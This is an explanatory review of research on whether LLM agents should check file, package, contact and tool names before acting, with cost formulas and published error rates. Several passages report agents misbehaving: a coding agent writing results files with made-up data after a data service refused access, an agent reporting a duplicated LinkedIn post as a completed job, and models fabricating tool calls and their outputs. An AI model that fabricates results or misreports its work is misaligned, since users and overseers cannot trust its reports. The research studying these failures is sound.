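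The same reply may be less helpful for a package or a contact, since the prompt doesn't contain all of PyPI or the whole address book. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reviews other earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, feedback that named acceptable alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50. In another, a database's raw error messages worked about as well as feedback that described how the database was organised.

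Even a reply that uses few resources may not suit every model. Claude invented no names with or without the added software, but in a sample of 60 it scored lower on a strict measure of success when the software was added. Akash and Gupta therefore recommend the software only for models that need it.

### Whether agents learn from the error

Acting first only works if the model responds sensibly when something fails. Tools for building agents are largely designed on the assumption that it will. As Woo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a tool's error into a message for the model, and a Google plugin retries a failed tool up to three times with prompts to reflect on the failure. OpenAI's current advice to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" also supports going ahead when uncertain, but only where the agent can undo a mistake.

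Smaller models often respond badly to error messages. Woo and colleagues gave six downloadable models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, a series of simulated tool failures. Some error messages identified exactly which value to change. One model made the correction 98% of the time, but the other five ranged from 2% to 80%. Those five corrected the call almost every time when the harness put the same error in a separate note instead of the tool's output.

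The researchers also ran a coding agent, using two Qwen3 models, on tasks where a data service refused access. In 5 of 12 runs, the agent wrote a results file anyway, with made-up data. When the harness repeated the error in a new message and told the model to inform the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. But that instruction only suits errors with a clear remedy. Woo and colleagues class a missing file as ambiguous, because the right response might be to try another path, run a different command or ask the user.

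More capable models recover from their mistakes more often, but far from always. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 mistakes by agents working in desktop applications and on websites. The agents corrected 54.8% of the desktop mistakes without help, but only 32.8% of those on websites. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its mistakes, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Half of the desktop recoveries took two steps or fewer, though the longest took 78. The mistakes included wrong names but also other errors, such as typing in the wrong box, and not all produced an error message.

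Agents completed 60.0% of tasks in which they corrected every mistake, but 18.0% when they corrected only some, about the same as when they corrected none (20.6%).

### Errors that show and actions that can be undone

Agents do worst when a tool returns a wrong result without an error. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents with faulty tool responses. The best agent, which used a DeepSeek model, passed 29 of the 40 tests with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, and 76 of the 80 other tests. The weakest, which used a Llama model, passed 13 of the 40 and 64 of the 80. In one test, the user asked for India's current population, the tool returned a 2011 census figure, and three of the five agents accepted it. An agent that checks only after an error has no reason to question such a result.

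Even programmers who prefer to act first and handle errors afterward make an exception for actions they can't undo. Code Calamity's *Is it easier to ask for forgiveness in Python?* recommends checking before irrevocable actions, and acting first for database changes that the program can reverse.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built this distinction into the software that runs an agent's tools. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the hotel reservation immediately and cancels it if a later step fails, but it holds the confirmation email until all the related steps have succeeded. In a test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

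If the config change and the email to Dana belonged to one group of actions, Atomix would hold the contract back when the config change failed. It would still send the contract to the wrong Dana if the other actions succeeded, because it relies on the developer to supply a separate check for meaning.

### When the error is wrong

An agent that reads errors usually assumes that a failed action did nothing. After a timeout, that assumption may be wrong. Suppose the mail tool sends a contract to Dana, but its confirmation reaches the harness too late. The harness reports a timeout, the agent tries again, and Dana receives two copies. If the action were a payment, the user would pay twice.

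In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) designed a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, that combines three safeguards to prevent this.

- **Checking the result.** After an uncertain outcome, the wrapper reads the current state of the system to see whether the action's intended effects are all present. Finding that an invoice exists is not enough, because the entry may lack its amount.
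- **Verifying before a retry.** The wrapper repeats the action only if this check shows that it didn't take effect. If the result is unclear, the wrapper waits and looks again.
- **Idempotency keys.** An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. To achieve this, the wrapper attaches a label to the action and uses the same label for any retry. A server that supports such keys carries out at most one action per label.

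The researchers compared the wrapper with an agent that retried immediately. Both used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator that injected timeouts and other faults. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The table shows the share of runs that duplicated an action, first with immediate retries and then with the wrapper.

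| Fault level | Customer account | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% → 0% | 32% → 0% |
| Medium | 44% → 16% | 52% → 16% |
| High | 72% → 20% | 76% → 20% |

Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and the comparison favours the wrapper because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A capable model might check without being told.

A separate test suggests that the check helped more than the retry. The agent completed about 58% of tasks when it retried immediately, 80% when it checked and never retried, and 72% when it checked and then retried if necessary. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. This kind of check fits well with acting first, because the agent makes it only after an ambiguous error.

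Such a check can still come too early. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a simulated task in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The first attempt timed out, so the agent listed the recent posts before publishing again. The original post then went through, 90 seconds into the task. The announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported that the job was complete.

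An idempotency key would have prevented the duplicate if LinkedIn's tool supported one and the agent had set it on the first attempt. In another run, an agent set a key for a Mastodon post, which made it safe to retry without checking. But the retry has to carry the same key. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key partly from the action's content and the time, so if a model rewords its post and submits it as a new action, the key changes and the server may publish both versions.

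## The case for checking only when it is worth the cost

People who favour selective checking want the agent to compare the effort of a lookup with the loss it is likely to prevent. Listing a folder takes the same effort whatever the agent plans to do there, but a wrong file name does more damage when the agent deletes the file than when it reads it. Supporters therefore think that checking every name wastes steps on actions that would fail harmlessly, and that always acting first is reckless when the file is a contract.

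### The break-even probability

The comparison uses three probabilities and three costs, with the costs all in the same unit, such as money, seconds or tool calls.

- *p* is the chance that the name is wrong.
- *s* is the share of wrong names that the lookup catches.
- *f* is the lookup's false-alarm rate, the share of right names that it rejects.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong name.
- *c* is the cost of the lookup.
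- *F* is the cost of a false alarm.

*L* excludes work the agent would have to do whether or not it checked first. If a lookup shows only that a name is wrong, the agent still has to find the right one, just as it would after a failed action, so that search does not count towards *L*.

An agent that acts without looking has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. An agent that looks first always pays *c*. It still loses *L* if the name is wrong and the lookup misses it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *s*). It also pays *F* if the name is right and the lookup rejects it, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)*f*. Adding these up and comparing the two totals, looking first is cheaper when

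*p* · *s* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *F*

The left side is the average loss that the lookup prevents, and the right side is its average cost, including false alarms. A perfect lookup catches every wrong name and raises no false alarms, so the condition simplifies to *p* > *c*/*L*, where *c*/*L* is the break-even probability. If the loss from a mistake is 100 times the cost of a lookup, the agent should check any name with more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

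For an imperfect lookup, the break-even probability is (*c* + *fF*) / (*sL* + *fF*), which can be well above zero even when *c* is close to zero. Althoubi's full check of shell commands took a few milliseconds, caught 96% of invalid commands and flagged 10% of valid ones. If a false alarm adds one step to the agent's work and an invalid command adds two, the check saves steps only when more than about 5% of commands are invalid.

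### How a few silent failures change the answer

*L* is an average over mistakes of very different sizes. Let *q* be the share of wrong names that fail silently. Then

*L* = *q* × (silent loss) + (1 − *q*) × (loud loss)

where the loud loss is the cost of a clean failure.

Suppose a lookup takes 1 unit of time, a clean failure takes 2, and a silent failure takes 5,000. The clean failure includes the failed attempt and a search that a directory listing would have made unnecessary. If a lookup takes three seconds, a silent failure takes a little over four hours, about an afternoon spent rebuilding an overwritten config file.

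| Wrong names that fail silently (*q*) | Average loss (*L*) | Break-even probability (*c*/*L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 50% |
| 1% | about 52 | about 1.9% |
| 10% | about 502 | about 0.2% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 0.02% |

When every wrong name raises an error, the break-even probability that a name is wrong is 50%, the same as when counting tool calls for acting first. If just one wrong name in 100 fails silently, the break-even probability falls to about 1.9%, because that one failure accounts for 96% of the average loss. When silent failures are at least this common, the loss from names that raise errors hardly matters, and the agent needs to know only whether *p* × *q*, the chance that this action will go wrong silently, is above 1 in 5,000.

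On these figures, each fixed policy is right for some actions. The agent can try a tool name without checking it, because the harness will reject an invented one, but it should look Dana up unless it is almost certain that Dana exists. A package falls between these cases, since a stranger may have registered a name the agent invented.

The formula also assumes that the lookup catches silent and clean failures equally often, but an existence check misses silent ones such as the wrong Dana. Suppose 10% of wrong names fail silently, and the lookup catches all the clean failures and none of the silent ones. It catches 90% of wrong names, so the formula gives a break-even probability of about 0.2%. The true figure is 56%, because the lookup saves 2 on each clean failure and nothing on each silent one, an average of 1.8 per wrong name. Anyone applying the rule to such a lookup has to work out the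 savings on silent and clean failures separately.

### Spreading the cost of one lookup

A single directory listing can check every file name in a folder. Suppose an agent is about to use 20 file names from memory, all in one folder. Each has a 4% chance of being wrong, and every mistake would fail cleanly at a cost of 2. Looking up one name would cost 1 and prevent an average loss of only 0.08. One listing would also cost 1, but it would cover all 20 names and prevent an average loss of 1.6. The listing costs 0.05 per name, which lowers the break-even chance of a name being wrong from 50% to 2.5%.

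An agent can also save checks when it uses one name many times. If it writes to Dana five times in an afternoon, it needs only one contact search, as long as the address stays the same. A listing of a folder that colleagues are editing goes out of date much sooner, so the agent may have to list the folder again before each write to it.

Mistakes are rarely independent, though. If they cluster, as Krycho's argument implies, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 names at a 4% error rate is lower than the 56% expected for independent mistakes. But each mistake the agent finds is then a reason to raise *p* for related names.

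### Value of information

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of a lookup its value of information, an idea Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). It is how much better someone can expect to do with a piece of information than without it. For a perfect lookup of a name that the agent would otherwise act on, this value equals *p* × *L*.

Information has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose a name has a 4% chance of being wrong and the agent will act on it whatever a perfect lookup shows. In 4% of cases the lookup raises the risk to 100%, and in the other 96% it lowers the risk to zero, so the average risk is still 4%. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking does not change the expected loss if the action is fixed. An agent that scored lookups by how far they reduced the risk of a fixed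 action would therefore never make one. If a harness looks Dana up, logs a warning and sends the contract anyway, the lookup has not made that email any safer.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the chance of disease is below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for both thresholds and trace the idea to an 1884 paper by Peirce on the profit from forecasting tornadoes. If we replace the disease with a wrong name and treatment with rejecting that name, their testing threshold equals the break-even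 probability for an imperfect lookup.

An agent can also skip the lookup above the upper threshold, where the name is almost certainly wrong, and ask the user straight away. Suppose that asking the user is as burdensome as 20 lookups, and that the agent would have to ask anyway if the lookup didn't find the name. A perfect lookup avoids the question only when the name is right, so the lookup is worth doing only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20.

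An agent also has reason to skip the check when the lookup is unreliable. Wang and colleagues show that when the possible loss is large enough, acting is too risky even after a favourable result, so the agent should skip the check and decline to act.

### Pandora's box

When a search involves several lookups, the agent has to choose their order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a problem of this kind. In it, Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward.

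Weitzman proved that a person who must pay to open boxes with uncertain rewards should assign each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should open the boxes from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and stop when the best reward so far is above the reservation price of every closed box. If all the boxes offer the same prize with different chances, she should first open the one with the highest chance of success per dollar.

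An agent looking for a missing config file can use the same ratio. Suppose the project folder has a 30% chance of containing the file and takes one call to list, while a backup drive has a 60% chance and takes ten calls to search. The agent should list the folder first, because it offers a 30% chance per call, compared with 6% for the drive.

Weitzman's Pandora has to open a box before she can take what is in it, but an agent can act on a name it has never checked. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops the requirement to open the box first. In one example, a student has a place at a school that could be worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Visiting the school costs 0.25. If not attending is worth 1.5, a visit would change the student's decision only if the school were worth 1. The student would then gain 0.5 by not attending. Since this happens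 a quarter of the time, the average gain is 0.125, which is less than the cost of the visit, so the student should enrol without visiting. This again compares *p* × *L* with *c*, where *L* is the shortfall from the next best option.

With several boxes the problem is much harder. The best order can depend on what Pandora has found so far, and Doval solves the problem fully only under particular conditions. Weitzman's simple ranking also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. An agent checking several related names through several tools can't rely on that assumption, so it will usually have to approximate.

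### Giving a model the probabilities

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, can apply this reasoning. Their method estimates the relevant probabilities separately and adds them to the prompt, which also includes the penalty for each step. The model then decides whether to gather more information or commit to an answer.

The simplest test was a version of Pandora's box with three boxes, one of which held a prize worth 1. At each turn the model could verify a box or commit to one. Each verification multiplied the final reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. In one game, the boxes had a 4%, 68% and 28% chance of holding the prize, and the discount factor was 0.2. Committing to the most likely box at once gave an average reward of 0.68, while verifying it first gave only 0.192, because the check cut any reward to a fifth.

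Ding and colleagues ran 100 games with and without the probabilities, and with the model's extended reasoning on and off.

| Probabilities in the prompt | Extended reasoning | Games that followed the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | On | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | Off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | On | 94% | 0.625 |

A perfect player would have averaged 0.649. The model needed to be given the probabilities and also allowed to reason about them. With reasoning off, it used its first turn in the example game to verify the 4% box.

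We can't infer much about the model's judgement from the 23% figure, because even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell which box was most likely without the probabilities. The 94% figure is more informative, because it shows that a small model can do the calculation when given the numbers.

The next test used 1,000 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The model could answer from memory or retrieve a document first. Retrieval multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65 that varied by question. Ding and colleagues estimated the chance that the model already knew an answer by asking for its confidence and correcting that figure using its record on other questions.

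| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Always retrieving earned the lowest reward, even though it was more than twice as accurate as never retrieving. This result depends heavily on the deduction for each retrieval, which ranged from 35% to 90% of the reward. With a fixed deduction, always retrieving would have beaten never retrieving as long as the deduction was below about 61% of the reward. Searching an address book before sending a contract would warrant a much smaller deduction. Most of the improvement came from letting the model choose whether to retrieve, and the probabilities added only 0.010.

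The last experiment was closer to a coding agent's work. The model had to answer a question about a CSV file without knowing which character separated the columns, which marked quotations, or whether to skip the first row. It could test these features one at a time, or guess and run its code. A small predictor used the file's name to estimate the probabilities of different formats (`tsv` in the name made tabs more likely, for example). Each test and each run reduced the reward. Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for a run from half to four times the penalty for a test.

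With prompting alone, adding the probabilities raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. The researchers also trained the model on the task by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward. With this training, adding the probabilities raised the average from 0.259 to 0.268. Without them, the trained model tested the format before running any code at every penalty level, even when the penalty for a run was only half that for a test. With them, it changed its approach as the penalty changed. The gain over training without the probabilities was statistically significant only at the two lowest penalties for running code, because testing first was already a good policy at the higher ones.

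The gains on both realistic tasks were small, and they came from one small model. A larger model might be better at judging when a check is worthwhile, even without help. On file reading, the model with probabilities was slightly less accurate than the one without, so its higher reward came from smaller penalties for tests and runs.

Bad estimates can also do more harm than none. The trained model's average reward was 0.203 when Ding and colleagues replaced the file-format probabilities with confidently wrong ones, and 0.251 when they gave every option an equal chance. The lowest possible reward in any of these tasks was zero, so none of them tested the rule on a rare, very large loss.

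### The same name at different stakes

Wang and colleagues built their system, AMV-Guard, for cases in which the same name can be used in actions with different stakes. In their example, an agent has a delivery address that the user gave it sixty days ago. It can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. A score based only on the age and source of the address would be the same for both parcels.

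AMV-Guard sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, the system works through these steps.

1. It identifies the remembered facts that the action relies on.
2. It estimates the chance that each one is wrong, and the loss if it is. A wrong recipient, for instance, has its own weight.
3. It makes the lookup with the highest expected benefit after costs, updates its estimates and repeats. If no single lookup is worthwhile, it considers pairs.
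4. When no further lookup is worth its price, it approves the action or declines it. If a lookup has shown that a fact is probably wrong, the agent has to propose a new action.

The researchers tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment, and often changed the facts after the agent had stored them.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Harmful approvals | Actions approved | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
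| Never check | 0 | 66.7% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 23.7% | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act, adapted | 0.12 | 63.6% | 96.9% | 67.7% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard used fewer resources than the policy of checking everything and approved no harmful actions. But it approved fewer than half of all actions, so much of its safety came from declining to act. In some test cases, lookups couldn't confirm certain facts or returned unreliable answers, and an agent can't make those cases safe by checking more.

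A static version of the system is a fairer comparison for the cost-based rule. It had the same information but did not choose each lookup based on the last result. The static version also approved no harmful actions, but AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks. The result for Calibrate-Then-Act is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues adapted the method to a setting it was not designed for. The share of outdated facts was also far higher than an agent would normally meet, which makes checking look more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

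An agent can use the same calculation to decide when to ask the user a question, such as which Dana should get the contract. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model assigns probabilities to what the user might want and simulates the likely answers to each possible question. It asks the question with the largest expected benefit after subtracting the burden on the user, and acts when no question is worth asking. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions.

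One of those alternatives was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, which the researchers had to retune for each task and cost of asking because *c*/*L* changes whenever the cost or the stakes do. A rule such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" can't suit both a guessing game and a medical diagnosis. But Dong and colleagues told the model the stakes, a reward of 1 for guessing the right animal and 10 for the right diagnosis, and nobody gives an agent such figures when it has to email Dana.

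### Losses too rare to measure

In practice, an agent has to estimate *p*, *q* and *L*. It can start with published error rates for *p*, and the model's own confidence may refine that estimate if it is reliable enough. *q* and *L* are harder to estimate because they depend on events the agent may never have seen.

Suppose 4% of an agent's names are wrong, 1% of those fail silently, and the costs are the same as before. Checking breaks even when about 1.9% of names are wrong, so at 4% the agent should check. Over 1,000 actions, separate lookups would cost 1,000, while acting first would cost about 2,080 on average.

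Suppose the agent acts first for 1,000 actions and keeps a log to learn how often things go wrong. It will make about 40 mistakes, and there is a 67% chance that none of them will be silent. In that case it will have lost only about 80, and acting first will look like an excellent policy. From its log, the agent would estimate that *q* is zero and the break-even probability is 50%. Yet 40 mistakes with no silent failures are also consistent with a *q* of up to about 7%, which would put the break-even probability below 0.3%. The agent therefore can't tell from the log whether a name with a 4% chance of being wrong is worth looking up. The log may also omit silent failures that did happen.

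A log of lookups has a similar gap. *ToolGate* (2026), a method for deciding whether an agent should make a proposed tool call, points out that a single run can't show exactly what a call was worth, because it doesn't show how the other choice would have turned out. *ToolGate* therefore learns from an indirect measure of which calls were decisive.

But rough estimates are good enough for many actions. If the loss from sending a contract to the wrong Dana is 500 instead of 5,000, the break-even probability is still only 0.2%, and an agent guessing an address surely has a higher chance of being wrong. Checking a tool name is not worthwhile on any plausible figures if the harness will reject an invented one. The estimates matter most for actions such as overwriting files and installing packages, where wrong names usually fail cleanly but sometimes don't. For these, a developer could set a loss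 for each type of tool in advance and assume that some mistakes will be silent unless the tool is known to reject every wrong name. If that assumption is too cautious, the agent will do some unnecessary lookups.

Even if a developer states the losses in the prompt, the model may not act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could answer a question or abstain, with a stated penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty was high, the best policy was to abstain on most questions, but the models still answered nearly all of them.

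*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), however, describes an earlier experiment in which leading models refused more often as penalties grew, although their choices still earned less than the best possible reward. The models chose better when answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected reward were separate steps.

These experiments tested whether models decline to answer, not whether they look up names, but both decisions require a model to weigh a risk against the downside of avoiding it. The experiments suggest having the model estimate *p* and the harness compare it with a threshold the developer sets. The review also reports that applying a threshold to a model's stated confidence after it had answered improved the results.

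Leaving the comparison to the harness also saves effort, because writing a paragraph about whether to list a folder may take a model more effort than listing it. When a lookup takes milliseconds and almost never raises a false alarm, such as checking that a program is installed, the harness can run it every time.

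## How often models name things that do not exist

The break-even rule requires a figure for *p*, the chance that a name is wrong. Published error rates run from zero to 100%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers count different things. Some researchers report the share of all names that refer to nothing, which comes closest to *p*. Others report how often a model attempts an impossible request, or how many failures were caused by names that don't exist. A model could do badly on either of the last two measures and still get nearly every name right in ordinary work.

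### Packages

In April 2026, Churilov, in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models almost 40,000 programming questions. About half came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Each model answered every question once, for a total of 199,840 answers. Software then collected the package names from install commands and import statements, the lines that load a library into a program.

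In November, Churilov checked the names against the live PyPI registry and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. A name counted as invented if two kinds of query failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, or if somebody had registered it only after the model used it. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Python names invented | JavaScript names invented | All names invented | Answers with an invented name |
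|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

All five models did worse in Python. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per name but the lowest per answer, because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an empty answer contains no wrong names.

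These figures replace higher ones, from 4.6% to 6.1%, in the study's first three versions. Those versions used an out-of-date list of packages and treated some correct code as wrong. For example, `import yaml` is correct Python even though the package's name is PyYAML. A harness that treats import names as package names would raise similar false alarms.

The best models have barely improved on this measure since 2024, when Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models on the same questions for *We Have a Package for You!* The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of package names on average, and the open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, which is almost the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking each model which packages a piece of code or a task required,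 while Churilov took them from the code itself. The newer models may also have seen the questions in training, which would lower their rates.

In 2024, JavaScript was the worse language. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming now causes more trouble, but did not test this.

The gap between the best commercial and open models has closed. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer study, does about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small open models are still much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 it named.

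Each of these models wrote its answer without access to a registry and never ran the code, so 4% or 5% is a reasonable starting value for *p*, the probability that a name is wrong before any lookup. But none of the models was working as an agent, and agents may try to install missing packages at a different rate because they may already have read the project's list of packages or searched the web. Retrieved information helps even small models. In the test with eight models, adding it to the prompt cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%.

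Churilov's data also give a rough figure for *q*, the share of wrong names that fail silently. For packages, these are invented names that somebody has since registered. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. With the other values used earlier, the break-even probability would be about 1.8%, so an agent with these error rates should look packages up.

That calculation treats all 25 registrations as harmful, but most may not be. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of them, and public records show malware in only one. If that was the only harmful one, the break-even probability rises to about 24%, and acting first looks better. But malware can do far more damage than an overwritten config file. If it does 100 times as much damage, the break-even probability falls below 0.5%. So for packages, whether to look first depends much more on the damage from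 a rare bad package than on whether models invent 3% or 5% of names.

### Tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when they have no suitable tool. For each of 296 tools, they wrote a request that only that tool could satisfy, then withheld the tool.

In the no-tool test, the prompt lists no tools, and the user asks something like "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" The model should say that it can't find out. It fails if it makes up a tool such as `get_current_time`, along with the tool's output. In the distractor test, the prompt lists one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model fails if it tries to use the calculator or invents a more suitable tool. A second model judges the answers.

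The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on the same tool tasks with the same rewards. The versions differed only in whether they had to write out their reasoning before acting. The researchers also tested newer Qwen3 models, which let the user turn reasoning on or off.

| Model | Failed with no tool | Failed with a distractor |
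|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to think before acting | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also raised both failure rates, so Yin and colleagues link the increase to reasoning, not just to practice with tools. But the model that reasoned also learned the tool tasks far better, with its score rising from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model that didn't reason. Part of the jump to 90.2% may therefore come from a stronger habit of calling tools. The effect was also much smaller in Qwen3-32B.

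These rates can't be compared directly with the zero invented tool names in 2,599 calls by Claude 4 models, because that test used ordinary tasks and counted only calls to tools that weren't on the list. It would not have counted a call to a listed calculator to find out the weather. Yin and colleagues gave models requests that no listed tool could satisfy, and counted calls like that one as failures. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, under which any tool call is a hallucination if no available tool fits the request.

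The two experiments also tested different models. Yin and colleagues' published comparisons cover Qwen and Llama models, not Claude, and the zero rate doesn't show what Claude does when nothing on the list will work. A registry check would catch only some of the failures in the distractor test, because it would reject an invented weather tool but accept the calculator, which exists.

The harness can also change the rate. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong-answer runs from 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of those runs, depending on the model. Often the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the answer contained the result the model had expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under this harness but in 93.5% when it used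 its built-in format for tool calls. A developer could prevent many of these fabrications by making the model wait for the output of each call before continuing.

### Whether the scores are right

Any such rate also depends on who or what decides that a model has failed. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 agent runs from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%).

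| Benchmark | How it scores a run | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Final database and text of the answer | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model judges the answer's claims | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Tool calls and simulated state | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the whole run | 30.5% |

Some scorers were too strict. In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scorer looked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another case, the scorer was too lenient. The user asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the request to a human without returning anything. The benchmark recorded a success because the database was unchanged. Repeating the whole LiveMCPBench test 23 times with the same model gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

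Vaghasiya and colleagues have their own benchmark to promote, but their examples are easy to follow and the errors are clear. The audit matters more for scores of overall success than for counts of invented names. Claude's rate of zero comes from checking whether tool names appear on a list, so it doesn't depend on a judgement about whether the task succeeded. The failure rates in *The Reasoning Trap* do depend on a model's judgement, so small differences between them deserve less trust than the rise from 34.8% to 90.2%.

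### Functions and their versions

A package can exist and still lack the function that a model calls. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for machine learning and scientific computing. In one task, models had to name a function from its description, without tools or extended reasoning.

The table covers functions that changed between versions of their library. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of answers that named a function found in no version. The second is the percentage that named a real function but the wrong one.

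| Model | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.3 / 10.1 | 8.1 / 19.1 | 18.5 / 15.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.7 / 8.0 | 1.5 / 11.1 | 3.8 / 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 / 9.9 | 1.3 / 12.9 | 5.5 / 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.1 / 7.6 | 8.1 / 13.0 | 19.5 / 12.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 52.9 / 14.4 | 19.7 / 29.2 | 42.8 / 20.6 |

GPT-4.1 invented a PyTorch function in 29.3% of its answers, and GPT-5.5, released a year later, did so in 6.7%. The share of answers naming a real function that didn't fit the description fell only from 10.1% to 8.0%. In all three libraries, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the wrong real function more often than they invent one. If other kinds of names follow the same pattern, an existence check will catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve.

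The models almost never named a function from the wrong version. They more often got a function's arguments (the inputs it accepts) wrong. When GPT-5.5 listed a function's arguments from memory, 4% to 6% of them belonged to a different version. An outdated argument may raise an error when the code runs, but choosing the wrong one of two real functions often won't.

In a separate task, where models filled in a missing call in real code, giving them a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the library's version number didn't raise it further. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models don't keep separate knowledge of each version that they could retrieve using the number. An agent is therefore likely to gain more from reading the installed library's documentation than from being told the version in its prompt.

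### Files and identifiers in agents' work

*StateMirror* comes closest to measuring how often working agents name things that don't exist. In its sample of coding-agent runs, annotators found that 9,595 of 120,801 calls, or about 8%, didn't fit the environment. Missing files and folders accounted for 43% of these, and missing packages, modules and functions for 42%. Most of the rest broke the format that a tool required. References to missing things therefore affected a little under 7% of all calls.

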